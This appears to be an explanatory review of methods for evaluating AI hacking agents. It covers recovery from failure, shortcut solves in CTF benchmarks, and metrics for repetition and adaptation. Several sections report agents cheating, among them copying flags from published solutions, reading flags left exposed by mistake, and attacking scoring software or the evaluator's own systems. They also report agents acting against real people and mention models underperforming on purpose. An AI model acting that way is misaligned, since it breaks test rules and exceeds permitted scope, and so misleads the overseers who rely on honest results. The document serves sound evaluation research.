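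Only two outputs got the label "hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or it may have formed them briefly in outputs that got a different label, since each output could have only one main label. Someone evaluating hacking agents would face the same problem with a label such as "interprets the error". An agent may diagnose an error in half a sentence before writing a long program to fix it, and a reviewer would probably label the whole message as programming.

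### Repairing faults and running the test again

Some failures that look like a lack of skill are caused by the test's rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes how the nonprofit reran the benchmark and analysed the transcripts with Docent, its own review tool. The newer model was 11.4 percentage points behind, but it ran out of time in 49% of attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. The instructions did not mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer model was ahead by 7 points.

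Unannounced time limits are therefore a plausible explanation for the lower score. The 7-point lead is less convincing, because leaving out the tasks with timeouts may also have left out the ones the newer model found hardest. Transluce could test this more directly by telling both models about the limit, or removing it, and rerunning every task.

*Reveree* tested fixes for its agents' failures. Its Codex agent had given up in 98% of its failed attempts, and adding a prompt telling it not to give up turned 10–15% of those failures into successes. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per task did the same for 14% of the failures of an agent using Claude Opus. In the attempts that still failed, agents often ran into another limit or used up the larger budget too. The original label had correctly described how those attempts ended, but removing that obstacle wasn't enough for them to succeed.

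If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will solve about 10% of the tasks it failed when they are rerun with no changes. An evaluator should therefore rerun the same failures with both the old and new prompts, and credit the new prompt only with the difference in success rate. The evaluator should also try the new prompt on tasks the agent had already solved, in case it makes those results worse.

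Refusals need a different fix, since a more persistent agent may just refuse more often. The evaluator could reword the instructions or ask the developer for a version of the model with fewer safeguards, then rerun the refused attempts. Reporting the scores from both versions is useful because the original score shows what a user gets from the model as released, and the new score is a better guide to what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards. A model might also underperform on purpose without refusing, and a search for refusals would miss that.

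## Checking that a solved task shows hacking skill

Suppose the agent attacking the notes website gets its format error and abandons the export feature. It then searches its own machine, finds a setup file that the evaluator forgot to delete, and reads the flag there. Another agent recognises the website from an old competition and submits the flag from memory. A third attacks the software that scores the test. All three adapted by replacing a blocked action with one that earned the score, but none showed that it could break into the website.

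Shortcuts are a particular problem in studies of recovery from failure. An agent that keeps trying after each failure has more chances to find a shortcut than one that breaks in on its first try and has little reason to look for another route. A persistent new model could gain more from shortcuts than an older model that gives up, and the gain would look like better hacking.

### Tracing a flag back to an attack

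*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* describes CTF-Abacus, a system that searches each transcript for an attack as well as a flag. The paper covers 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four CTF benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2. An attempt counted as failed once it had cost $3.

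In the scaffold, a planning agent hands work to subagents, so CTF-Abacus first sorts all the actions by time. It then labels each action with a technique and with one of five phases of a break-in: preparation, gathering information, analysing weaknesses, exploiting a weakness, and what the intruder does afterwards.

The verdict then depends mainly on two events, the flag's first appearance and the first real attack. A program can search for the flag's first appearance and note whether it came from the target's environment, an outside source or the model's own reasoning. Finding the first real attack takes judgement, so CTF-Abacus uses a language model for that. If the flag came from the target after a real attack, the solve is execution-backed. For the agent on the notes website, the corrected request is the attack, and the flag appears in the reply. The agent that read the forgotten file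 made no attack before the flag appeared.

CTF-Abacus had no official solutions to work from, so it can identify that an agent carried out a real attack, but not whether it was the one the challenge's author intended.

Two models from different developers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately judged every usable attempt. Other models audited the labels blind and gave them an average of 98.3 out of 100 for how well they fitted the transcripts. However, each auditor came from the same family as the judge it audited, so both could have made the same mistakes. Better evidence comes from security researchers, who judged a sample of 92 attempts without seeing CTF-Abacus's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of its verdicts that no attack had taken place, so some of the solves it rejected were probably real.

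### Where 1,056 flags came from

After the researchers removed 47 unusable attempts, 1,388 remained, and the agents had recovered the flag in 1,056 of them.

| How the agent got the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| Carried out an attack first | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

Counting only execution-backed solves lowered the models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. This rule is harsh because it excludes flags that agents worked out by reasoning. In a reverse-engineering task, for example, an agent may read a program closely enough to calculate the flag without running anything, which is the skill the task is supposed to test. If solves by reasoning also count, the average reduction is about 12 points instead of about 21.

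In 151 of the cases with unsupported flags, the agent came across a flag that the challenge exposed directly, while only 17 involved recall or an outside source. An evaluator who checks only for memorised answers would therefore miss most of the problem. For example, Fan and colleagues audited CyberEvolver's successes for flags that agents submitted before doing any real work, or that the earlier results did not support. They found little sign of direct recall. But a flag that an agent reads in an exposed file appears in the earlier results, so the second check would not catch it.

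Deleting a few bad challenges wouldn't solve this either, because only five challenges exposed their flags to all six models. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had both execution-backed solves and other solves. The researchers also tried a simple check, which searched for suspicious words in the command that first produced the flag. It picked out 28.2% of the execution-backed solves and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it didn't distinguish between them. The same command can reflect careful analysis or a lucky find, depending on what came before it in the attempt.

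The correction was similar for all six models, which is reassuring for comparisons between them. It still changed their ranking, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new orders, probably because several models had close scores. But all six were among the strongest models available at the time. An older model might find fewer exposed flags, and part of a newer model's lead over it would then come from shortcuts.

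### Steady progress and wide searches

To gauge how steadily each agent advanced, the researchers also measured the share of its moves between phases that went forward. This share was 0.80 for genuine solves and 0.50 for shortcuts.

Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a solve counts as execution-backed only if it includes an attack, and an agent that attacks has usually gone through more phases. Some other differences depend less on the definitions. For example, agents wrote a report in 24.8% of unsupported solves but 1.8% of execution-backed ones, and this pattern mostly held when the researchers compared solves of the same challenge.

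Steady progress isn't the same as adaptation, and measuring it may even count against agents that adapt. The agent that rewrites its request on the notes website gathers information, analyses the code, attacks, returns to the code after the error, attacks again and reads the note. Four of the five moves between these steps go forward, so it scores 0.80. An agent that knew the right format from the start would make three moves, all forward, and score 1.00, so the measure rewards getting the request right the first time more than recovering well from an error.

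The shape of an agent's path also depended far more on the task than on the model. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), its association was 0.08 to 0.10 with the model, but 0.26 to 0.29 with the type of challenge and the benchmark. If one model advances steadily and another wanders, an evaluator should therefore first check that both were attempting the same tasks.

The same caution applies to the paper's most striking claim about behaviour. Agents used the widest range of techniques on Cybench, where they also recovered the fewest flags. These are the medians across the six models:

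| Benchmark | Techniques per attempt | Flags recovered | Share of those that were genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode | 2.5 | 79% | 64% |
| Hack The Box | 5.5 | 87% | 81% |
| CTFTiny | 6.5 | 86% | 86% |
| Cybench | 9.0 | 36% | 62% |

The researchers describe the Cybench result as "thrashing, not skill", which is close to undirected switching. But harder tasks could cause both the wide search and the low score. An agent that solves an easy task stops after a few techniques, while one that is still stuck keeps trying more until it has spent its $3 budget. An agent that sensibly tests nine ideas would also get the same count as one that tries nine at random.

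Other results from the same study are also hard to explain as thrashing. Genuine solves used more techniques than shortcuts did (5.2 against 4.3), so using many techniques doesn't by itself indicate poor skill. At least one Cybench task may also have been broken. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target and eventually took the flag from a solution the competition's organisers had published. Even a skilled agent will search for a long time when the target is unreachable. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* quotes an independent review of the Hugging Face incident, which similarly observed that impossible tasks drive agents to "explore widely" for ways to cheat.

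The low Cybench score is suspicious because Anthropic reported a near-perfect score for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Kouremetis (2026) points out in *Every Model Cheats* that Anthropic's score came without an audit for cheating. Cheating might explain some of the difference, but the spending cap, the scaffold and unreachable targets could also explain a lot of it.

With only four benchmarks, the data can't separate thrashing from difficulty. A better test would compare attempts at the same task after equal spending. If the agents that had tried more techniques by that point went on to succeed less often, the thrashing explanation would be more convincing.

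### Agents that break the rules

Some shortcuts take an agent outside the limits of the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or against the rules, and that an agent takes to reach its goal by a route the task shouldn't permit. The definition doesn't require any intent to deceive. AISI used a language model to review cyber transcripts from five models, none of which it had prompted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of each model's 475 runs that included an attempt:

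| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures could be too low because the reviewing model may have missed some cases. They also count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results.

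More capable models didn't cheat noticeably more or less often, and AISI thinks training methods matter a great deal. So an increase in cheating doesn't obviously explain why newer models score higher, at least among these five.

AISI didn't report how many of the attempts followed a failure, but in its most extreme case, the task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The agent kept looking for a way to cheat and eventually tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes similar behavior. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they left the permitted route to look for answers, but this didn't raise their scores.

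Reviewers need to compare the agent's actions with the rules, because asking the model afterwards is not reliable. The models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning was often no help either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases.

CAISI looked for successful cheating and found much less of it. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs contained a solve due to cheating. CAISI identified three cases with GPT-5 and one with o3 in which the agent found the flag or a walkthrough online. Agents also found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. Every model guessed at flags on at least one task, but no guess was right.

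Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found far more cheating. Under the basic prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The two studies are hard to compare directly because CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all logs, while Kouremetis's 37.1% is a share of passes. If a tenth of CAISI's logs were solves, for example, 0.3% of logs would be 3% of solves. The remaining large gap could be due to CAISI's older models or to differences in what the agents could access.

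Telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Kouremetis's strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a prompt against cheating made four models cheat more.

The latest models may cheat less, although the rate depends heavily on the test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of general tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Opus 5.5 on a different general benchmark.

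Evaluators can also make cheating harder. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people during one of them. It has since tightened internet access and started monitoring runs as they happen. These changes make results harder to compare over time, because an agent without internet access loses legitimate help as well as ways to cheat. If an evaluator tested the old model with access and the new one without it, the evaluator should rerun both under the same rules.

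### New challenges and reused ones

An agent can't recall or look up the solution to a challenge that has never been public. *CTFusion* therefore enters agents in live competitions. The agents share one team account, but the software keeps their progress separate and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so they hardly disturb the human contestants.

The researchers tested three models, each with two scaffolds, in five competitions held in 2025. With up to three attempts per task, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges on average, compared with 14.4% of those in a benchmark that reuses tasks from 2017 to 2023.

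Competition ratings suggested the two sets were about equally difficult. But those ratings cover whole events and are only a rough guide to individual tasks, so harder live tasks could still explain part of the gap.

The researchers also ran a more direct test on the reused challenges by telling one scaffold's agents to ignore anything they already knew about the task and rely on their own reasoning. Across two models, the number of solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This difference could be due to chance. The instruction may also have discouraged agents from using general security knowledge, which they were allowed to use.

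The evidence about looking up solutions is stronger. Adding web search to that scaffold raised its success rate on the reused challenges from 12.6% to 24.1%, which is 62 more solves out of 540. The researchers counted 71 attempts at cheating in the logs, of which 63 involved copying a flag and 8 using a published solution. If most of those attempts succeeded, they could account for the entire gain.

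The three models ranked in the same order on live and reused challenges, so an old benchmark may still be adequate for comparing models of a similar age. Comparing an old model with a new one is much riskier, because people may have published solutions between the two models' training cutoffs. The newer model would then seem to need less recovery from failure because its training data included the solutions.

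### When an unplanned route counts as skill

An agent that ignores the intended attack may still have done something impressive. In the ExploitBench task where GPT-6 Astra switched flaws, OpenAI had assigned it a 2023 flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and supplied the patch that fixed it. Astra instead used a 2024 flaw to take control of the program, and ExploitBench gives full credit to any attempt that achieves such control.

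This attack on outdated software worked, and an attacker facing the same old version could do the same. But it doesn't show that Astra can turn a newly described flaw into an attack, which the task was meant to test. The substitute would also fail against any version in which the developers had fixed the 2024 flaw.

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) measured how common such substitutions are. Each of the benchmark's 898 tasks contains a real flaw that the agent must turn into a working attack. They counted the flags that agents captured, then used model reviewers to decide whether the agent had exploited the assigned flaw.

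| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the assigned flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |

GPT-5.5 captured 145 more flags than GPT-5.4, but 79 of that increase came from captures that didn't use the assigned flaws. An evaluator who counted only flags would greatly overestimate how much the newer model had improved at the assigned task. Counting only captures that used the assigned flaws would avoid this error but miss a big increase in the model's ability to find other ways in.

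Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it concluded that it couldn't exploit the assigned flaw and searched the program for new ones. The second response clearly shows adaptation, and finding a new flaw may well be harder than exploiting a given one. Wang and colleagues call these captures an important sign of capability. They still base their main score on the assigned flaw, because other flaws may be easier or already known to the model and a fixed target allows a fairer comparison.

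On 58 transcripts that experts had labelled, the model reviewer GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both of its errors, Opus 4.6 credited an agent with using the assigned flaw when the agent had used a different one. Opus 4.6 was the only reviewer for the Mythos Preview runs, so Mythos Preview's count of 157 may be slightly too high.

Whether a route should count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the goal is to estimate the danger from an attacker, a reasonable test is whether the route would also work on a real target. Using a different flaw in the same program would work, and so would using a published attack on software that its owner hasn't updated. Copying a flag from a competition write-up would not, because a real company's data isn't in a write-up. Exposed files are harder to judge. Real intruders do find passwords in forgotten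 files, so an agent that searches for them shows a useful habit, but finding a flag that the evaluator left behind by mistake is weak evidence of how often that habit would work. An agent that breaks into the evaluator's own systems has shown skill against a real target, but not against the one in the task. Evaluators should report the break-in as a security incident and leave it out of the score.

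They should also set the rules before the test and tell the agent what they are. CAISI found that its own instructions had been both too loose and too strict. In its test of known flaws, it hadn't told agents that they must use the specified flaw, and some had knocked the server offline by other means. It had also banned agents from looking up any further information, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code to study it. Under the new rules, agents may download the source code but may not look up detailed analyses or ready-made attacks, and any attempt that doesn't use the specified flaw fails. In cyber tests generally, CAISI now lets agents install software and visit approved websites.

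Requiring agents to use the assigned flaw causes a different problem when that flaw can't be exploited. According to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its targets. On these tasks, an agent gets a zero whether it correctly recognises the problem and stops, goes on to break in another way, or repeats a hopeless attack for two hours. Evaluators comparing how models respond to failure should therefore identify these tasks and either score them separately or leave them out.

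## Measuring repetition and adaptation

After setting aside broken tasks and shortcuts, an evaluator can compare models by counting what their agents do after each failed action. Three rates are useful:

repeated-failure rate = failures followed by substantially the same action ÷ all failures

informed-change rate = failures followed by an action that uses what the failure showed ÷ all failures

recovery rate = failures followed by verified progress within k steps ÷ all failures

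The repeated-failure and informed-change rates describe what the agent did, while the recovery rate describes the result. On the notes website, the agent made an informed change when it went back to the source code after the format error. Two steps later, its corrected request returned the administrator's note, so the failure also counts as recovered if k is at least two. If an agent stops after a failure, it has no next action to label, so the evaluator should report giving up separately.

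Some failures produce no error message, so an evaluator who counts only error messages would miss them. For example, a request may return a normal page with nothing useful on it, or the agent may be relying on an outdated belief about the target. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, assesses recovery from "state inconsistencies", among other skills.

### Three runs with 60 failures each

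Suppose three agents attack the notes website and each fails 60 times. Agent A resends its malformed request after 45 of them, while B and C each repeat themselves only 3 times. A and B each make 6 informed changes, and C makes 42.

| Agent | Repeats | Informed changes | Other changes | Repeated-failure rate | Informed-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 6 | 9 | 75% | 10% |
| B | 3 | 6 | 51 | 5% | 10% |
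| C | 3 | 42 | 15 | 5% | 70% |

The repeated-failure rate distinguishes A from the others but not B from C, although B mostly switches at random and C mostly adapts. The informed-change rate distinguishes B from C but not A from B, so the evaluator needs both rates. The AISI model that vacillated between approaches might also have had a low repeated-failure rate.

If a reviewer mistakes a tenth of B's 51 other changes for informed ones, B's informed-change rate rises from 10% to about 18%. An error of that size would not eliminate the gap between B and C, but it might eliminate a small gap between two models.

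### When two actions count as the same

Gumaan, whose small models often repeated failed tool calls, counted repeats in two ways. The first count included only exact copies of a call that had already failed in the same run, and the second also included calls that differed only in spacing or argument order. The two counts agreed in every set-up, so nearly all the repeats were literal copies.

Exact matching misses retries that differ only superficially, but a looser rule can count useful refinement as repetition. In one *Autonomous Adversary* run, an agent needed four attempts to prepare a machine for later steps. Early attempts failed on formatting errors, a later one failed on permissions, and a rewritten version worked. All four had the same purpose, but the change in errors suggests the agent was making progress. A practical rule is to count a repeat automatically when both the action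 and its result are substantially the same, and to have a reviewer check less obvious cases.

If an evaluator compares each action only with the one before it, an agent that keeps switching between two failed requests will have a repeated-failure rate of 0%, because it never sends the same request twice in a row. Comparing each action with every earlier failure in the run, as Gumaan did, gives a rate close to 100%.

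*TIDE* (2026) studies agents on puzzles and simulated tasks. It measures longer cycles with a "loop ratio", the share of actions that belong to a cycle identical to the one just before it. If an agent walks to another room and back three times, the first round trip counts as exploration and the other two as loops, which gives a ratio of 4/6, or 67%.

An agent may call the same tool several times in a row even when no call has failed. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, notes that the agent may be fetching further pages of results or looking up several items. It therefore describes its count of such calls as a measure of repetition, not of recovery from errors.

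*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a repeat only when the agent takes the same action in the same state, and it ignores the first two times. An agent that sends the same bad request five times gets three repeats under this rule but four under the repeated-failure rate. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The rule works best in simulations, where the software has access to the full state, because a real server may have changed even though it returns the same error.

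### When repeating is the right choice

Some attacks depend on timing or on how a program arranges its memory, so an identical attempt may work after many failures. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, an agent has about a 6% chance of succeeding within three attempts and about a 64% chance within fifty. An agent that repeated the same attempt and succeeded on the fiftieth would have a repeated-failure rate of 100%, even though it was right to persist.

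At other times a retry makes sense because conditions have changed. For example, a request for a restricted page may work once the agent has logged in as a different user.

An evaluator who controls the target can settle many disputed cases by sending the repeated action a hundred times, each time first restoring the target to its state just before the repeat, to see whether the action ever works. If it does, those repeats belong in a separate category. This test doesn't show whether the agent had any reason to expect success, so a reviewer should still check the transcript for evidence of one.

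*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a security task built to study how agents decide whether to retry. The agent's preferred route returned an unclear result. In one version a retry would work, and in another the result would stay unclear. The researchers couldn't compare the versions because agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro generally switched to another route straight away, and none of the 20 runs reached a second unclear result.

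All 18 runs that reached the first unclear result still completed the task, so abandoning the preferred route did no harm. If there had been no other route, the same habit would have made the agents fail a task that one retry could solve. Both models would have had very low repeated-failure rates either way.

### When a change counts as informed

The informed-change rate requires the most judgement. A reviewer can ask whether the next action would have made as much sense after a different failure. Looking up the right format is a sensible response to a format error but not to a permission error. Guessing the administrator's password makes about as much sense after either error, so the error probably didn't prompt it.

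Looking only at the next action can be too strict, because an agent may finish a scan before responding to the error. The reviewer should therefore read a few actions ahead, using the same number for every model.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) also uses the agent's stated reasoning. Its researchers found web-browsing runs in which a model kept repeating an invalid action. They recreated the situation at that point and tested what models did next. Among agents that changed course, they distinguished those that acknowledged the repetition from those that did not mention it.

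An agent can acknowledge a failure without using the information it provides. For example, it could write that its request has now failed three times and then start guessing passwords. An agent may also fix the format of its request without explaining why, and the fix would be good evidence that it had understood the error.

### When a step counts as progress

Agents sometimes act as if they had made progress when they haven't. In several *Autonomous Adversary* runs, agents carried on as if they had valid administrator credentials after every attempt to find some had failed. The researchers had chosen a signal of success for each step, such as the contents of a protected file. The model behind the agents also acted as judge, in a separate role, and credited a step only if it saw that signal. Shao and colleagues also require evidence in the transcript and give no credit for merely attempting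 the right action.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* gives agents partial credit for progress on a challenge. Its benchmark, DeepRed, divides each of ten CTF challenges into checkpoints based on a published solution, such as recovering a password or gaining access to the machine. Ten models attempted each challenge three times, with up to 60 steps each time. The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and no other model exceeded 22%. Agents did better on familiar kinds of website attack than on challenges that required unusual discoveries or adaptation over many steps.

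The researchers excluded expensive models, and the ones they tested are no longer current, so the 35% figure is weak evidence of what the best agents can do today. After reading transcripts, they attributed many failures to poor planning, weak use of memory and insufficient adaptation, rather than to missing knowledge. The 35% figure alone doesn't establish this. To calculate a recovery rate, an evaluator would also need to know when the agent reached each checkpoint and which failures came before it.

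DeepRed used one model to summarise each transcript and another to compare the summary with the checkpoints. The researchers measured agreement with human raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The best pair of models scored 0.72, close to the average of 0.78 between two humans. With one of the summarising models, the score fell below zero with every judging model. Summaries would be even riskier for counting repeated failures, because a good summary of progress may leave out most of the failed commands.

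Checkpoints based on one solution can also miss progress by another route. In one *Autonomous Adversary* run, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of the 20 steps in its own plan. It never obtained the administrator credentials required for the remaining step, but it found another way to read the protected file. An evaluator should credit the final result even when the agent skips a checkpoint.

Evaluators should report results for several values of k, because a small k misses slow recoveries and a large one counts progress that had little to do with the failure. If each failure is counted separately and k is five, an agent that fails four times in a row and then makes progress gets four recoveries, while one that makes progress after a single failure gets only one. Counting each unbroken string of failures once avoids this.

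### Do agents that loop fail more often?

In several studies outside hacking, AI models tended to fail more often when they looped. *DeLoop* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85% and 68%. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), where a model tried to open a mechanical puzzle, settings with more looping had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.69).

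Repeats can also take up most of a failed run. *Stop Going in Circles* found that they made up 48%, 88% and 77% of all steps in failed tasks on three benchmarks. On the first, ALFWorld, agents still completed 14 of the 44 tasks in which they repeated themselves.

These comparisons don't show that looping caused the failures, since harder tasks and longer runs both give agents more chances to loop. Similarly, a link between changing approach and success doesn't show that the change helped. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) found more repetition in failed runs and more shifts to a different kind of action in successful ones. Some of those shifts were the agent moving from finding a bug to fixing it, so they may be a result of progress.

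Gumaan manipulated repetition directly in an experiment with one half-billion-parameter model and 24 tasks. Initially, 31% of the model's failed calls repeated an earlier failed call, and it solved 42% of the tasks. Blocking calls that had already failed cut the repeats to 8% but left the success rate at 42%. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition, but success rose to 58%. The model is far weaker than the ones that worry evaluators, but the experiment shows that repetition and success can change independently.

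The scaffold can also hide repetition. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares two agents whose scaffolds stopped a run if the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same observation. This caps the repetition rate. Repeats made up 21% of one agent's actions and 19% of the other's, and the agent with fewer repeats often seemed to fail because its plan drifted off course.

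### Forty targets and almost no repetition

Hacking agents can avoid repeating themselves and still fail most of the time. *CTFExplorer* puts 40 vulnerable websites and web services in one environment, where agents have to find the targets, choose which to attack and decide when to move on. The researchers tested six models:

| Model | Redundancy | Correct flags, as a share of 40 targets |
|---|---|---|
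| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.76% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.62% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.66% | 12.5% |

Low redundancy wasn't enough for a high score. However, the measure counts repeated observations, not repeated commands. An agent could send a failing request many times and still have low redundancy if it recorded the result only once. The figures therefore don't establish that these agents rarely repeated failed commands.

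The paper also reports each model's exploration efficiency, which it defines as the number of targets solved divided by the number explored. The reported figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 64.5%, but Gemini solved 11 of the 40 targets it explored, so the figure should be 27.5%. DeepSeek's should be 20%, not 21.05%. The other four figures match the definition. After the correction, Gemini is only about 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which explored fewer targets.

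The scaffold has several ways to keep agents from getting stuck. Each agent has a small budget and, after using 50% and 80% of it, reviews its own history for unproductive patterns. If the review is favourable, the agent can ask for more budget, up to four times. Otherwise a supervisor model summarises the work, including the failed attempts, and writes a more specific task for a new agent. After three agents have failed on the same target, a critic model joins and can tell the current agent to change direction.

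In one example, the first agent suspected a flaw, and its successors confirmed it and worked out how the website was filtering their requests. The critic then suggested several untried techniques, and the sixth agent used one of them to capture the flag in four rounds. This success depended on about 20 failures by earlier agents, although the sixth agent's transcript looks like a quick solve. The critic also wrongly called the sixth agent's work a hallucination after the scaffold had already accepted the flag. To measure the model's own adaptation, evaluators should label changes that follow a critic's hint separately from changes the agent made unprompted.

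*CTFExplorer* concludes that adding agents mostly prolongs failure. Solved targets took one or two agents on average, while unsolved targets took about four to nine. But the scaffold stops as soon as it finds a flag, so unsolved targets would use more agents even if each new agent had a good chance of success. GPT-5.2's solve rates in the experiment behind this conclusion were 55–62.5%, which is hard to reconcile with its 17.5% in the main results.

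### Variety doesn't measure adaptation

An evaluator might hope to detect adaptation by counting how many kinds of attack an agent tries. Lim, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *CyBiasBench*, measured this kind of variety. They ran 630 sessions with five agents against three web applications and sorted the agents' requests into ten families of attack. In 180 of the sessions, the agents chose their own attacks:

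| Agent | Families tried per session | Share of attempts in the session's most-used family | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 7.7 | 45.2% | 30.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.2 | 34.5% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 4.1 | 50.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1 | 66.6% | 31.7% |

Codex and Gemini kept to a few attack families, while the other three agents tried most of them but used some more than others. These preferences were fairly stable across four prompts, which differed in whether they listed the families and in how the agent had to report its work. On average, changing the prompt altered the mix of attacks less than changing the agent did.

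In the other 450 sessions, the prompt asked the agent to concentrate on one family. Agents followed this request more closely when they already favoured that family, but their usual success with it had no clear effect on how closely they followed the request. All five agents had a lower average success rate when given this request, although GLM's fell by less than one percentage point.

More varied sessions weren't reliably more successful either. Only Codex, which had the lowest success rate, did better in its more varied sessions. Lim and colleagues measure variety by entropy,

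H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of attempts in each family. An agent that divides its attempts equally between two families has an entropy of 1 bit. It gets the same value whether it alternates at random or spends half the session on one family, learns that the target isn't vulnerable, and moves to the other for good. Entropy ignores the order of the attempts, and adaptation depends on that order.

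The study doesn't establish whether stable preferences mean that agents ignore their failures. An agent may return to a family because its last attempt there revealed something useful. A more direct test would measure whether an agent makes fewer attempts in a family after failing there, and more when an error suggests that the attack nearly worked.

### Giving every model the same failures

Even with perfect labels, rates from ordinary runs can make a better model look worse. Suppose an older model makes 40 simple errors and 20 difficult ones. It recovers from 80% of the simple errors and 10% of the difficult ones, for an overall recovery rate of 57%. A newer model makes none of the simple errors and recovers from 20% of the same 20 difficult ones. Its overall recovery rate is 20%, although it recovers from difficult errors twice as often as the older model.

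Gumaan avoided this problem by giving every model the same failed actions, because larger models' own mistakes are rarer and harder. The recreated situations in *MIRAGE-Bench* have a similar advantage. An evaluator could do the same with a hacking task by copying a run just after a failure and having each model continue from there. The models would be continuing work they hadn't chosen, so the evaluator should also check how they respond to their own failures.

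Planted failures must be hard enough to distinguish the models. Shao and colleagues built a task in which the agent's preferred route worked in one version and failed in two others, where only a six-step alternative worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro completed all 30 runs, so the task couldn't show which model recovered better.

The agents also have to reach the planted failure. In another of the researchers' tasks, agents had to find a piece of information and use it many steps later. Flash found the information in only 6 of 15 runs and completed 5 of those, so its low overall success rate of 5 in 15 came mostly from not finding the information rather than from poor memory. If an agent fails before it reaches the obstacle under study, the run belongs in the overall success rate but not in the recovery rate for that obstacle.

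## Testing whether better recovery explains a higher score

Suppose a newer model repeats fewer failed actions than an older one, makes more informed changes and solves more tasks. Better recovery may have raised its score, or it may just know more about computer security. To tell which, an evaluator has to change one possible cause, hold the others fixed, and see whether the score changes.

### Five comparisons

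| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two models in one scaffold | Tasks, tools, instructions, budget | Everything about the model |
| One model with and without an aid against repetition | Model, tasks, budget | How easily the agent can repeat itself |
| Two models continuing one failed attempt | The error, earlier discoveries, state of the target | The model, from that point on |
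| One model with and without a missing fact | Model, tasks, budget | One piece of knowledge |
| Two models on fresh tasks | Tasks, scaffold, budget, lack of a published solution | Everything about the model except its recall of solutions |

Running two models in the same scaffold is the easiest of these, and trends over time are hard to interpret without it. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hardest private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. The results came from different models in different scaffolds, and Irregular attributed the rise to a combination of better reasoning, training data and tools. Using a shared scaffold would rule out better tools, but not better reasoning or training data, because a new model differs from its predecessor in everything that training has changed. The scaffold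 may also suit one model better, as the open terminal seemed to do in Cybench.

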